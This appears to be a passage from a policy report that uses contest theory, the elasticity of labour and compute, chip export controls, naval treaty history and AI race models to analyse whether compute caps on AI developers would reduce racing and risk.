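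In Pastine and Pastine's model, a cap always lowers total spending if the leader has any head start and its money goes at least as far as the laggard's. For example, with a head start of 0.1, the laggard has to outspend the leader by 0.1 to draw level, which is a twentieth of the most the laggard would ever spend. According to the model's formulas, a cap of 0.9 then reduces total spending from 1.15 to 0.65 and the laggard's chance of winning from 12.5 percent to 2.5 percent. With no head start, the same cap raises total spending from 1.25 to 1.8.

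This happens because the cap no longer restrains the leader. A laggard that spends the full 0.9 only matches a leader that spends 0.8, so the leader never needs to reach the limit. More than half the time, it spends just over 0.8 and is certain to win. An inspector who saw this might conclude that the cap was too loose to matter, although it had cut spending almost in half. Pastine and Pastine similarly argue that Canada's campaign spending limits could have had an effect even though 89 percent of candidates in two federal elections spent less than nine-tenths of what the law allowed.

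A cap on the share of compute used for research works similarly, since the company with the most chips gets the largest allowance. Szech notes that unequal caps like these are similar to a single cap under which the less restricted side wins every tie. A percentage cap should therefore be much less likely to backfire than one that gives every company the same absolute allowance, at least until companies start buying chips to enlarge their allowance. However, a percentage cap also has the drawback of securing the leader's position.

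In the example with a head start, the cap also raises the leader's expected profit from 6.1 to 7.2. With no head start, the cap cuts expected profit from 6 to 3.1. A leading AI company could therefore have a commercial reason to support a cap. Critics of campaign limits similarly suspect that incumbents passed them to protect themselves. A cap could still be a good idea, but the leader's support for it is weak evidence that it would reduce the leader's profit.

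Che and Gale's effect, in which a cap raises total spending, can return if the laggard gets more from each unit of spending than the leader does. For example, if each unit the laggard spends counts for 1.5 and the leader starts 0.2 ahead, they spend 1.68 in total without a cap, and the laggard wins 19 percent of the time. A cap of 2 raises the total to 1.97 and the laggard's chance of winning to 92 percent, because the leader would have to exceed the cap to match the laggard's maximum effort. A cap of 1 lowers the total to about 0.93, and a cap below 0.4 gives the advantage back to the leader.

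This might describe an AI follower that copies the leader's published methods and avoids its failed experiments. But the 92 percent figure is hard to believe. Pastine and Pastine warn that such figures come from assuming that the challenger's advantage never wears off. If a challenger's money goes further only because voters don't know the challenger yet, that advantage would disappear once voters knew both candidates equally well. Likewise, an AI company that gains by copying would have less to copy as it caught up.

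### Luck

Fang's finding that the effect disappears in a simple lottery contest also holds for these two rivals. Without a cap, and with values of 8 and 2, the leader spends 1.28 and the laggard 0.32, for a total of 1.6. As a cap tightens, the laggard spends more, up to 0.5 under a cap of 0.5, but the total keeps falling and is 1.0 at that cap.

In the auction, the laggard stays out three-quarters of the time, so a cap that brings it back in can increase spending a lot. In the lottery, the laggard always spends something because even a small amount buys a real chance of winning, so a cap has much less discouragement to undo.

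How much luck does it take? Che and Gale point out that the auction and the lottery are both cases of a formula by the economist Gordon Tullock:

p₁ = x₁ᴿ / (x₁ᴿ + x₂ᴿ)

When R is 1, the contest is the simple lottery. As R rises, spending matters more and luck less, and as R approaches infinity the contest becomes the auction. When R is 1.5, a company that spends twice as much as its rival has 2.8 to 1 odds of winning, up from 2 to 1 in the lottery, so the rival still wins about a quarter of the time.

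In a new calculation with values of 8 and 2, a cap of 1 raises average total spending when R is 1.5. Without the cap, the leader spends 1.06, and the laggard spends 0.67 about 40 percent of the time and otherwise nothing, for an average total of 1.32. With the cap, the laggard always competes and spends 0.70, so the total rises to 1.70. The effect first appears at an R of about 1.2.

So luck keeps a cap from increasing racing only if it plays a large part in who wins, and the more unequal the rivals are, the larger that part must be. Someone who thinks that doubling a research budget roughly doubles a company's odds of being first can mostly disregard Che and Gale's effect, but someone who thinks the bigger spender nearly always wins can't.

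### Caps that companies can exceed

Che and Gale's cap is rigid. In *Caps on Political Lobbying*, a comment on their paper, Kaplan and Wettstein argue that real caps usually aren't. For example, baseball teams that exceed the salary cap pay a luxury tax, and the University of Oregon followed strict rules on recruiting student athletes but spent $3 million on a football locker room.

Kaplan and Wettstein find that a flexible cap doesn't raise total costs if both rivals face the same costs. Each company can be treated as choosing how much to pay, including any fines, rather than how much research to do. The company that pays more also does more research, so it wins, as it would without a cap. The cap changes how much research a company gets for its spending, but not how much either company is willing to pay or who is likely to win.

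Suppose the government sets a cap of 0.9 in the original example and charges a fine equal to any excess. The companies still pay 1.25 in total, and the laggard still wins one time in eight. But on average they spend only 1.06 on research, and the other 0.19 goes to the government. The fine therefore reduces research spending without the risk of drawing in the laggard.

Che and Gale (2006), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, replied that a flexible cap can still backfire if it raises the leader's costs more than the laggard's. They call this an equalizing shift and prove that it always raises the rivals' total costs. Whether a penalty has this effect depends partly on whether it is a fine.

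Suppose both companies value the prize at 2, but raising money for a unit of research costs the leader 0.25 and the laggard 1, perhaps because investors trust the leader more. Without a cap, they together do 1.25 units of research at a total cost of 0.50. A fine for exceeding a cap of 1 has to come out of the same funds, so the same fine costs the laggard four times as much as the leader, and the leader's relative advantage doesn't change. If the fine equals the excess, total cost stays at 0.50 and research falls to about 1.09 units.

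If the fine is replaced with a penalty that hurts both companies equally, such as a risk of prison for executives, and the penalty is set at 1 for each unit above the cap, the leader's advantage narrows. The laggard stays out 56 percent of the time instead of 75, total cost rises to 0.88, and research rises to 1.33 units. In this example, the tougher-sounding penalty produces more research than having no cap. A penalty so severe that nobody would risk it amounts to a rigid cap.

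Che and Gale's reply also covers rivals who compete with both money and effort. If the leader relies more on money, a cap on money can constrain only the leader. The cap then raises the leader's costs but not the laggard's, so their total costs rise. Under reasonable conditions, the laggard also wins more often. A compute cap could have this effect if the leading AI company led mainly because it had more chips, while its rivals relied more on clever research.

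Even a cap enforced by fines is no longer neutral when the judge of the contest favours one side. *Caps on Political Contributions, Monetary Penalties and Politician Preferences* (Pastine and Pastine, 2009) considers a politician who already leans towards one lobbyist's policy. The other lobbyist has to give more to overcome this preference, so it is the first to reach the cap and pay fines. The cap therefore helps the favoured side. If that side also values the prize less, the contest becomes more even and total contributions can rise.

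Pastine and Pastine show that any binding cap makes money less likely to change the politician's decision, even though contributions can go up. An AI cap could have a similar effect if, for example, a government preferred to buy from the smaller of two companies. Both might spend more on research, but the outcome would depend less on which of them had spent more.

### When one developer knows more

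Che and Gale expected their result to hold even when neither rival knows how much the other values winning, provided that one is known to be more likely to lead. Sahuguet proved that it does, although the rise in spending in his example is tiny.

Another kind of uncertainty may be more relevant to AI. Two companies can compete for the same prize when one knows more about its value, perhaps because it has seen what its unreleased models can do. Einy, Haimanko and colleagues (2016), in *Common-value all-pay auctions with asymmetric information and bid caps*, find that Che and Gale's main results carry over to this case. High caps don't change total effort, even when they bind, and some lower caps increase it.

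A small example, calculated for this report, illustrates the size of the effect. Two companies compete for a prize that is equally likely to be worth 1 or 9 to both of them, and only one company knows which. Without a cap, each spends 1.5 on average, for a total of 3. Caps between 2.75 and 5 don't change that total, but a cap of 2.2 raises it to 3.3. Under that cap, the uninformed company always spends 2.2. The informed company spends 2.2 if the prize is worth 9 and nothing if it is worth 1, which averages 1.1.

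The 10 percent increase comes from the company that knows less. The cap reduces its winner's curse by guaranteeing it at least a tie when the prize is worth 9.

Einy and colleagues also show that knowing more can be a disadvantage. Under a cap of 0.8 in the same example, the uninformed company makes an expected profit of 1.95 and the informed one 1.85. The informed company knows when the prize is worth only 1, and a 50% chance of winning it is then worth less than the 0.8 it would have to spend, so it stays out and its rival wins unopposed. A cap could therefore reduce what an AI company gains from private knowledge of its own models. If the companies' values also differed, this effect would combine with the others, and the total could rise or fall.

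### Experiments and election spending

Laboratory experiments can test the effect directly because the experimenter sets what the prize is worth to each participant. In *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants*, Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2022) ran all-pay auctions in which the prize was worth more to some participants than to others, and varied the bid cap and the tie-breaking rule. Using these rules to strengthen the weaker contestants significantly reduced discouragement, which supports the proposed mechanism. They also found that caps can increase total spending, as the theory predicts.

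Participants didn't follow the equilibrium exactly. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues could explain most of the departures with level-k reasoning, in which people think only a limited number of steps ahead about what others will do. In other laboratory all-pay auctions, participants often spend more in total than the prize is worth, especially in early rounds. If AI companies overspent like this, their total spending without a cap would be higher than the theory assumes, so a cap would be more likely to reduce it. In the example, the two companies could bid up to 4 in total without a cap, but a cap of 0.9 limits them to 1.8 however badly they reason.

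Outside the laboratory, most evidence from elections suggests that limits reduce spending. Pastine and Pastine's paper on incumbents reviews several studies. One by Palda and Palda compared 95 Ontario constituencies in the 1979 Canadian federal election and found that candidates spent 58 cents more for every extra dollar the limit allowed. Constituencies where campaigns cost more may also have had higher limits, in which case the figure overstates the limit's effect. Gross and colleagues studied elections for US state governors from 1978 to 1997 and found that voluntary limits, combined with public funding, reduced spending by both incumbents and challengers. The study can't separate the effect of the limits from that of the funding.

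Milligan and Rekkas found that lower spending limits led to closer results in Canadian federal elections, which fits the first half of Che and Gale's mechanism, in which the cap evens the contest. Che and Gale cite research showing that close elections attract larger contributions, which gives the second half some support. Together these findings suggest that a cap might raise spending, but the Ontario study found that candidates spent less under lower limits. Any extra competition the limits caused there was evidently too weak to outweigh their direct effect.

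Che and Gale note that real spending on US congressional campaigns doubled between 1976 and 1992, after Congress limited contributions. They don't treat this as proof, because much else changed in those years and donors could get around the limits by giving to political parties. The limits also applied to what each donor could give, not to what a candidate could spend, so they are only loosely comparable to a cap on an AI company's own budget.

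Elections also differ from AI development in ways that affect how a cap works. A candidate can't win next year's election by spending more this year, whereas an AI company can use what it learns from one model to build the next. Incumbents are usually well known before the campaign begins, and that kind of head start makes a cap reduce spending. If leading AI companies have a similar advantage, the findings about elections are a fair guide to how a cap would affect total spending, but the cap might then protect the leader from competition.

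## The case that a cap shifts racing to other inputs

A developer that can't buy more compute can still hire more researchers, look for better algorithms, buy more data or give its finished models longer to work on each question. It can also spend less on safety. People who hold this view expect a compute cap to change how developers race, but doubt that it would make them race much less.

Whether a cap shifts racing to other inputs depends on how well those inputs can replace the capped one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists five inputs whose shortage could hold back AI research: human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running AI models as researchers, training compute, and data. Developers will respond to a cap on compute by hiring more good researchers if those researchers can do without most experiments, but they will have less reason to hire if researchers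 can do little without experiments.

### Compute and labour in a contest

A small example shows the range. It is a new calculation, not taken from any published model. Two equal developers compete in a lottery contest for a prize of 100, and each buys compute and research labour. The two inputs combine multiplicatively:

research output = compute^0.6 × labour^0.4

A developer's chance of winning is its share of the two developers' combined output. When they are level, 1 percent more output raises that chance by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth 0.25. One percent more compute adds 0.6 percent to output and is worth 0.15, so each developer spends 15 on compute, the point at which 1 percent more would cost 0.15. By the same reasoning, each spends 10 on labour, for a total of 25.

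Now a regulator halves compute spending by capping it at 7.5. One percent more labour still adds 0.4 percent to output, so labour spending stays at 10 and total spending falls to 17.5. Both developers have lost the same amount of output, their odds haven't changed, and neither gains by hiring more than before.

If the inputs are perfect substitutes, so that a unit of labour can replace a unit of compute exactly, each developer raises its labour spending to 17.5. Its total spending stays at 25, and the cap only shifts money from compute to labour.

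Economists measure the cases in between with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of labour to compute rises when compute becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to labour. It is 0 when developers need the inputs in fixed proportions, 1 when the inputs' contributions multiply, and infinite when the inputs are perfect substitutes. Without the cap, each developer would spend 15 on compute and 10 on labour in every row of the table.

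| Elasticity of substitution | Labour spending under the cap | Total spending | Research output compared with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 50% |
| 0.89 | 9.5 | 17.0 | 64% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 17.5 | 66% |
| 2.58 | 13.9 | 21.4 | 81% |
| Infinite | 17.5 | 25.0 | 100% |

Total spending never exceeds 25, because a developer's two inputs, valued at the margin, are together always worth 25 to it in this contest, and a developer under the cap pays less for its compute than the compute is worth to it. Substitution can therefore undo a cap here, but it can't make total spending rise as it does in Che and Gale's auction.

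Few people can do frontier AI research, and if developers bid for the same few, extra spending on labour will mostly raise salaries. Spending would then recover, but research output would not, so a cap would slow AI progress more than the last two rows suggest.

### Can researchers replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, offer what they describe as a first estimate of this elasticity for frontier AI research. They collected data on staff, wages, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. Whitfill and Wu examined how much companies increased compute per employee in response, and estimated an elasticity of 2.58. If that estimate is right, compute and labour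 replace each other easily, and a cap that halves compute in the example would cut total spending by only about a seventh.

But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best current models, and those models have grown faster than chip prices have fallen. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, measured as its research compute divided by its training compute. These experiments became more expensive relative to researchers. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers doesn't help without more experiments.

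The data don't show which of the two estimates is right, and the plausible values cover most of the table. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated chip prices differently, which would make compute and labour slightly complementary.

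The two versions also imply different effects for different caps. If researchers are short of near-frontier experiments, a limit on total research compute would hold them back. A limit on the size of a single model, like Aguirre's, could make it easier for them to improve algorithms than it is now. The frontier would stop growing while a company's research compute kept growing, so the company could run more experiments at full frontier size each year.

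This matters more once AI models do the research. Whitfill and Wu ask whether AI that could fully replace human researchers would set off runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips. If the elasticity is below 1, the chips limit how much research gets done, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then run away only if algorithms got easier to improve as they got better, to the point where human researchers alone could set it off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, no such limit exists and runaway progress becomes plausible, so freezing the number of chips might not prevent it.

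AI systems that do research run on compute, so a cap covers them if it applies to all research compute, not just training. Even that cap would restrict them less as algorithms improved, because the same chips could run more copies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that more capable models shrink the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The paper's model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments or training, which could still slow progress.

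### Better algorithms, more data and longer answers

Developers already get much of their progress from better algorithms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. The report also cites a 2024 study that found algorithmic efficiency improving roughly two- to sixfold a year, so matching an earlier result takes between a half and a sixth as much compute as it did the year before.

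Multiplying the two rates shows that effective compute, which is physical compute adjusted for better algorithms, grows 10- to 30-fold a year, or 3.3 to 4.9 doublings. If a cap froze training compute and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still double 1 to 2.6 times a year. The cap would remove about half to 70 percent of the doublings. If a cap cut training compute to a tenth, better algorithms would bring effective compute back to its old level in 1.3 to 3.3 years, though by then developers without a cap would be far ahead.

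In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale and used it to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. Their direct estimates range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but they consider this method unreliable. They describe their overall results as higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it.

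*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total algorithmic gain of about 3,360 times over a decade, where an earlier study had found 22,000 times. That is about 2.3 times a year instead of 2.7, a small difference for a regulator. More importantly, the paper finds that the gain depends on how much compute a developer uses. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny training run, algorithms may have improved only twentyfold over the decade, less than hardware did. Most of the gain at large scale came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which underlies today's language models and has an advantage that grows with size.

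If that pattern holds for future algorithms, past rates of progress overstate what developers could achieve under a cap. Part of the measured progress came from using methods at ever larger scale, and a cap would stop that part. It would also prevent the large runs researchers use to learn which methods are worth scaling up. But a capped developer would move more people and money into algorithms, and nobody has measured how much faster algorithms would then improve.

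Data and the computation used to run models are harder to separate from ordinary business. A model can give better answers if it computes for longer, so a company that has reached a training cap can still improve its product by using more computation on each reply. The AI Futures Project would allow this for outside customers, but it expects companies to exploit the exception. For example, a company could have an outside firm use its models to generate and grade training data, then buy the data back. The firm's computation would count as customer use even though it served capability research. The Project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. Auditors with inside access would check compliance, and harsh penalties and whistleblower protection might do much to enforce the agreement.

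### Chip export controls as a test

In October 2022 the US government barred exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. These controls are the closest thing to a real test of whether developers replace a restricted input with others, because they limit only chips and leave Chinese developers free to buy the other inputs.

DeepSeek's response is the best known. The company trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the first set of rules. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and sets aside part of each chip to compensate for the slow links between chips. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which reasons at length before it answers and so uses more computation for each reply. The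 substitution view predicts these choices. But American developers also wanted to save computation, and OpenAI had released a model that reasons at length some months earlier, so the chip shortage can't be the only cause.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had been about seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the United States' share of the world's AI compute at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. If Chinese developers had equally good algorithms and a fifth of the compute, they would be roughly six to eight months behind, with effective compute growing 10 to 30 times a year.

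The observed gap is about the size that a shortage of chips alone would produce. On these figures, Chinese developers have kept up with American algorithms, but the shortage hasn't led them to algorithms good enough to make up for having less compute. The match could be a coincidence, since national totals are a poor guide to how much compute went into the largest training runs, and much of both countries' compute is used to serve customers.

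The controls also did not fully cut off Chinese companies, which bought chips before the rules took effect, rented computation abroad and obtained some chips through smugglers. Washington kept changing the rules as well. In 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, another chip made for China, and then allowed them again. Some of China's algorithmic progress came from the United States, through published research and distillation. The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and worse algorithms to steal.

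A follower under export controls can learn from a leader with plenty of compute, but if all developers had the same cap, there would be no such leader to learn from. The Chinese experience therefore probably overstates how well a whole industry could replace compute with other inputs. It is also weak evidence about total spending, because the controls gave American companies no reason to cut theirs.

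### Savings on safety

Safety research uses the same chips as capability research, so a developer short of compute might save on safety to stay competitive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examine when this would happen. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Performance rises with the compute spent on it, with an exponent of β. Safety rises with safety compute but can fall as performance improves:

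safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

The exponent θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable, and A is a constant. Each developer's relative performance determines its chance of winning. A developer with safety s avoids causing a disaster with probability s/(1 + s), and a disaster caused by either developer destroys the prize.

Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive compute makes identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose a developer halves the compute it uses for safety and for capability. Doing less safety work divides safety by 2^α, but a less capable system is easier to make safe, which multiplies safety by 2^(θβ). Overall, safety improves only if θβ is greater than α.

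They vary the price of compute, but a cap on each developer's total compute works the same way in their model. A developer at the cap divides its compute as it would if a high price had led it to buy only that amount. A new calculation with their formulas illustrates the size of the effect when α and β are both 0.5, A is 10, and a disaster causes no loss beyond the prize. Doubling the price of compute, or capping compute at about half its former level, lowers the chance of a safe outcome from 62 to 58 percent if θ is 0.5. If θ is 1.5, the same change raises the chance from 82 to 84 percent.

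Both effects are small, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Jensen and colleagues think a strong conflict between performance and safety is probably more likely, which favours a cap, but they note that there is much less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does. A regulator could mostly avoid the question by capping only the compute used for performance. With the same exponents and any θ above zero, that cap always makes the outcome safer in the model, but someone would have to distinguish performance work from safety work.

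Jensen and colleagues also find that giving one developer cheap enough compute can reduce the chance of a disaster to any desired level. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can win easily and use the rest of its compute for safety. Smaller subsidies can backfire by intensifying the race. Where performance and safety conflict strongly, helping the more productive developer is usually better than helping its rival. This gives some support to caps set as a share of each company's compute, which preserve the leader's advantage, over equal absolute caps, which bring rivals level. However, compute is the only input in their model, and they checked their claims numerically at many chosen values instead of proving them.

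### Minimum safety shares

A regulator can also decide where the freed resources should go. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes that, once automated research crosses a danger threshold, the government should encourage companies to move compute and staff into serving customers, building applications or making the research safer. The AI Futures Project's safety floor is a stricter version of this proposal.

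Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates how much such a floor could reduce risk at a single company. The company starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent serving customers. Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's judgment that full-speed development would carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. He assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Raising that share to 14.8 percent with compute taken from serving customers then cuts the risk to 57.7 percent. Using more of the safety compute early cuts it further, to 51 percent, because knowledge gained early makes all later development safer. In that plan, safety's share starts at more than a third of all compute and falls to 5 percent by the halfway point.

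If the company instead halved the share of its compute that goes to capability research, the takeoff would end only about four months later, in month 22 rather than month 18, because compute keeps growing and the slower company has more of it at each later stage. In Gan's baseline, it is better to take the compute for safety from customers alone if the company could use more than 63.5 percent of its compute to serve them once the takeoff ended, up from 45 percent at the start. Otherwise, it is better to take some from research as well. If research responds only weakly to compute, as it would if staff could easily replace chips, taking compute from research causes less delay and becomes the better option.

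So far, this model has covered one company whose rivals don't respond. In his paper on prizes, Gan requires three racing companies to spend at least 25 percent of their compute on safety. They respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute, which leaves nothing for customers, and the risk falls only to 53.6 percent. By his formulas, it would have fallen to about 46 percent if they had kept research at 50 percent, so the extra research cancels about a quarter of the safety floor's benefit. His companies get no income from customers, so they give up customer compute much more readily than real ones would. Still, a safety floor alone lets companies race harder with the rest of their compute, which is a good reason to also set a minimum share for customers.

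Enforcing either floor would require better accounts than companies now keep. Gan reports that Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool and estimates that about 6 percent of its research compute goes to safety, based on best-effort labels covering one week in 2026. He also calculates from Anthropic's registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. A 70 percent customer floor would therefore require a huge change and create a strong incentive to relabel research as customer service.

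### Battleships and cruisers

In 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop an expensive arms race. They limited their total tonnage of battleships, the most expensive weapon in that race, and mostly stopped building new ones for ten years. The treaty also limited each cruiser, a smaller and faster warship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it didn't limit how many cruisers a navy could have.

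The navies moved their rivalry to cruisers. Britain, Japan and the United States all built ships close to the 10,000-ton maximum, which became the usual size for a new heavy cruiser. A conference in Geneva failed in 1927 because Britain and the United States couldn't agree on cruiser limits, and the three navies didn't accept a cap on total cruiser tonnage until 1930.

Cruisers were an imperfect substitute for battleships, because an 8-inch gun could do little against battleship armour. The treaty led navies to cancel battleships that would have cost far more than the cruisers they built instead. Naval spending fell in the early 1920s, though it was falling anyway after the First World War. This outcome is close to the middle of the table above, because only some of the spending moved to cruisers. If the treaty is a guide, regulators should expect to extend a cap to new inputs, and rivals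 may take eight years to agree on the extension.

### After the cap ends

Even a cap that works may only postpone progress. While it lasts, researchers keep finding better algorithms and companies keep collecting data and chips, and they can use all of it at once when the cap ends. The AI Futures Project accepts that this could happen even during a full pause on training, when companies could generate data for later use and engineers would keep making models cheaper to run.

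In Gan's model, a company's research capacity doubles every twelve months if the share of compute it uses for research stays constant. By a new calculation from his formulas, a company that pauses for twelve months at the start but keeps adding chips would then get through the takeoff in about 11 months instead of 18. It would finish only about five months late, so the rebound would cancel more than half of the delay. Better algorithms and stored data would cancel more.

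Continued growth in the stock of chips reduces the pause's safety benefit less than it reduces the delay. Under the same formulas, the pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 52 percent, compared with 40 percent if the stock of chips had also stopped growing. The risk falls because safety researchers have an extra year before the dangerous stages, and moving through those stages faster doesn't undo their work. Gan notes that an early pause can reduce risk even when nobody learns anything, because the company then spends less time at each dangerous level. That conclusion depends on his assumption that a step up in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year. People who fear a sudden release of stored progress would dispute this assumption, since governments and safety researchers would have less time to react to each new model.

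Battleship building also rebounded. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, the limits on total tonnage lapsed at the end of 1936, and Britain, the United States and Japan all began new battleships in 1937. But a battleship took about four years to build, and the British companies that made heavy armour and guns had shrunk for lack of orders, so the navies couldn't quickly make up for the lost years. AI companies could make up for lost time faster, because a cap on training or on research shares lets them keep buying chips. A government that wanted a slower rebound could limit the stock of chips as well as their use, or raise the cap in steps.

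## The case that monitoring and trust decide the outcome

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. If companies already want to slow down and lack only assurance that their rivals will too, a cap matters less than whether each company can observe and trust the others' restraint.

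The models behind this view measure racing by how far or how fast the frontier advances, or by how much safety developers give up to win. They provide little information about total spending.

### When it is dangerous to know a rival's strength

More information doesn't always make a race safer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and a maximum, µ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins, where

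score = capability − safety

The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. The teams' enmity towards each other, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who builds a successful AI, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can draw level by choosing s − Δ, and its AI would then work with only that probability. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s to the follower. The leader can therefore afford just enough safety to make overtaking unattractive:

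leader's safety = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60 percent risk of disaster. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more takes no risk at all.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones are careful. When capabilities vary a lot, a dangerous winner is then rare, because both teams have to be weak for that to happen. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

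| Enmity | Maximum capability (µ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

By the same formulas, if enmity is 1, learning the rival's capability never makes the race safer on average, and makes it more dangerous whenever µ is above 1. If enmity is 0.5, it does so only when µ is above about 1.67. So public knowledge does harm when rivals are hostile and capability counts for much more than cutting corners. The race is safest when teams don't know even their own capability, but a company can hardly avoid learning how good its own models are.

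The number of teams matters more than what they know about capabilities. With five teams, enmity at 1 and µ at 2, the risk is 60 percent if no team knows any team's capability and 67 percent in both of the other cases. A low cap could therefore do more harm than publishing every team's capability if it drew new contenders into the race, as it can in Che and Gale's model.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their version, a rival with score k₁ wins with probability

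p₁ = e^(m×k₁) / (e^(m×k₁) + e^(m×k₂))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and m measures how decisive the race is. When m is 0, the winner is random. As m grows without limit, the model turns into Armstrong and colleagues'. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. At that level, a developer that is level with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 65 percent by giving up a tenth of the full range of safety. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer, because rivals that can see they are far apart stop cutting corners and even close ones gain less from doing so.

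Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. A compute cap might therefore reduce danger in another way. If companies could no longer get ahead by training a larger version of last year's model and had to rely on uncertain discoveries instead, they would gain less of an advantage from small sacrifices of safety.

The paper illustrates the theory with Cold War history. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States hurried a satellite programme it had not treated as urgent, and launched its own satellite four months later. The two countries were close and both knew it, so the race sped up. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also boasted of a missile lead he didn't have. American officials believed they were behind and built quickly, and by 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles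 and the Soviet Union had 4.

The missile case is weaker support for the theory than it seems. The theory predicts that a leader will ease off once it can see it is far ahead. The Americans learned in 1961 that they were far ahead, but they kept building and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The cases were also chosen to match the model's predictions, so they show how the mechanism could work but don't test it.

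*Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of races between states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a wider gap between rivals lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

In all of this work, information means knowledge of how strong a rival is, and in the first two models each side chooses its safety level once and can't react to the other's choice. Fudenberg and Koh instead study knowledge of what a rival is doing, in a game where each side can respond. Seeing a rival's restraint can make a race safer, even when seeing the rival's strength would make the race more dangerous. An inspector could in principle reveal only the restraint, by certifying that a company had stayed below a cap without publishing how good its models were.

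### Where two companies would stop

*Racing to Ruin* models two companies that advance their technology at the same constant speed until they decide to stop, and a company that stops can never restart. Each company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development also creates a shared risk of disaster, which depends on the more advanced of the two technologies. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

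A company that continues for another moment raises all its future profits by some percentage and risks losing them all. Fudenberg and Koh define a stopping limit as the first point at which this risk is at least as large as the percentage gain to a company whose rival is level with it and about to stop. If the companies see each other's decisions immediately, neither continues past the limit in any equilibrium. A company whose rival has stopped at the limit would also choose to stop, even though nobody could catch it, so each company knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and stop too.

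One of their examples, the score contest, shows how much rivalry matters. The prize grows at a rate β with a company's own technology. The companies' shares of it depend on who is ahead, and γ measures how strongly. The hazard starts at λ₀ and grows at a rate κ. The limit is then

stopping limit = (1/κ) × ln((β + γ/2) / λ₀)

or zero if the hazard is already too high at the start. Take β = 0.3, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2. If γ is 0, so that the companies split the market evenly whatever they do, the limit is about 1.01. If γ is 1, it is about 3.47.

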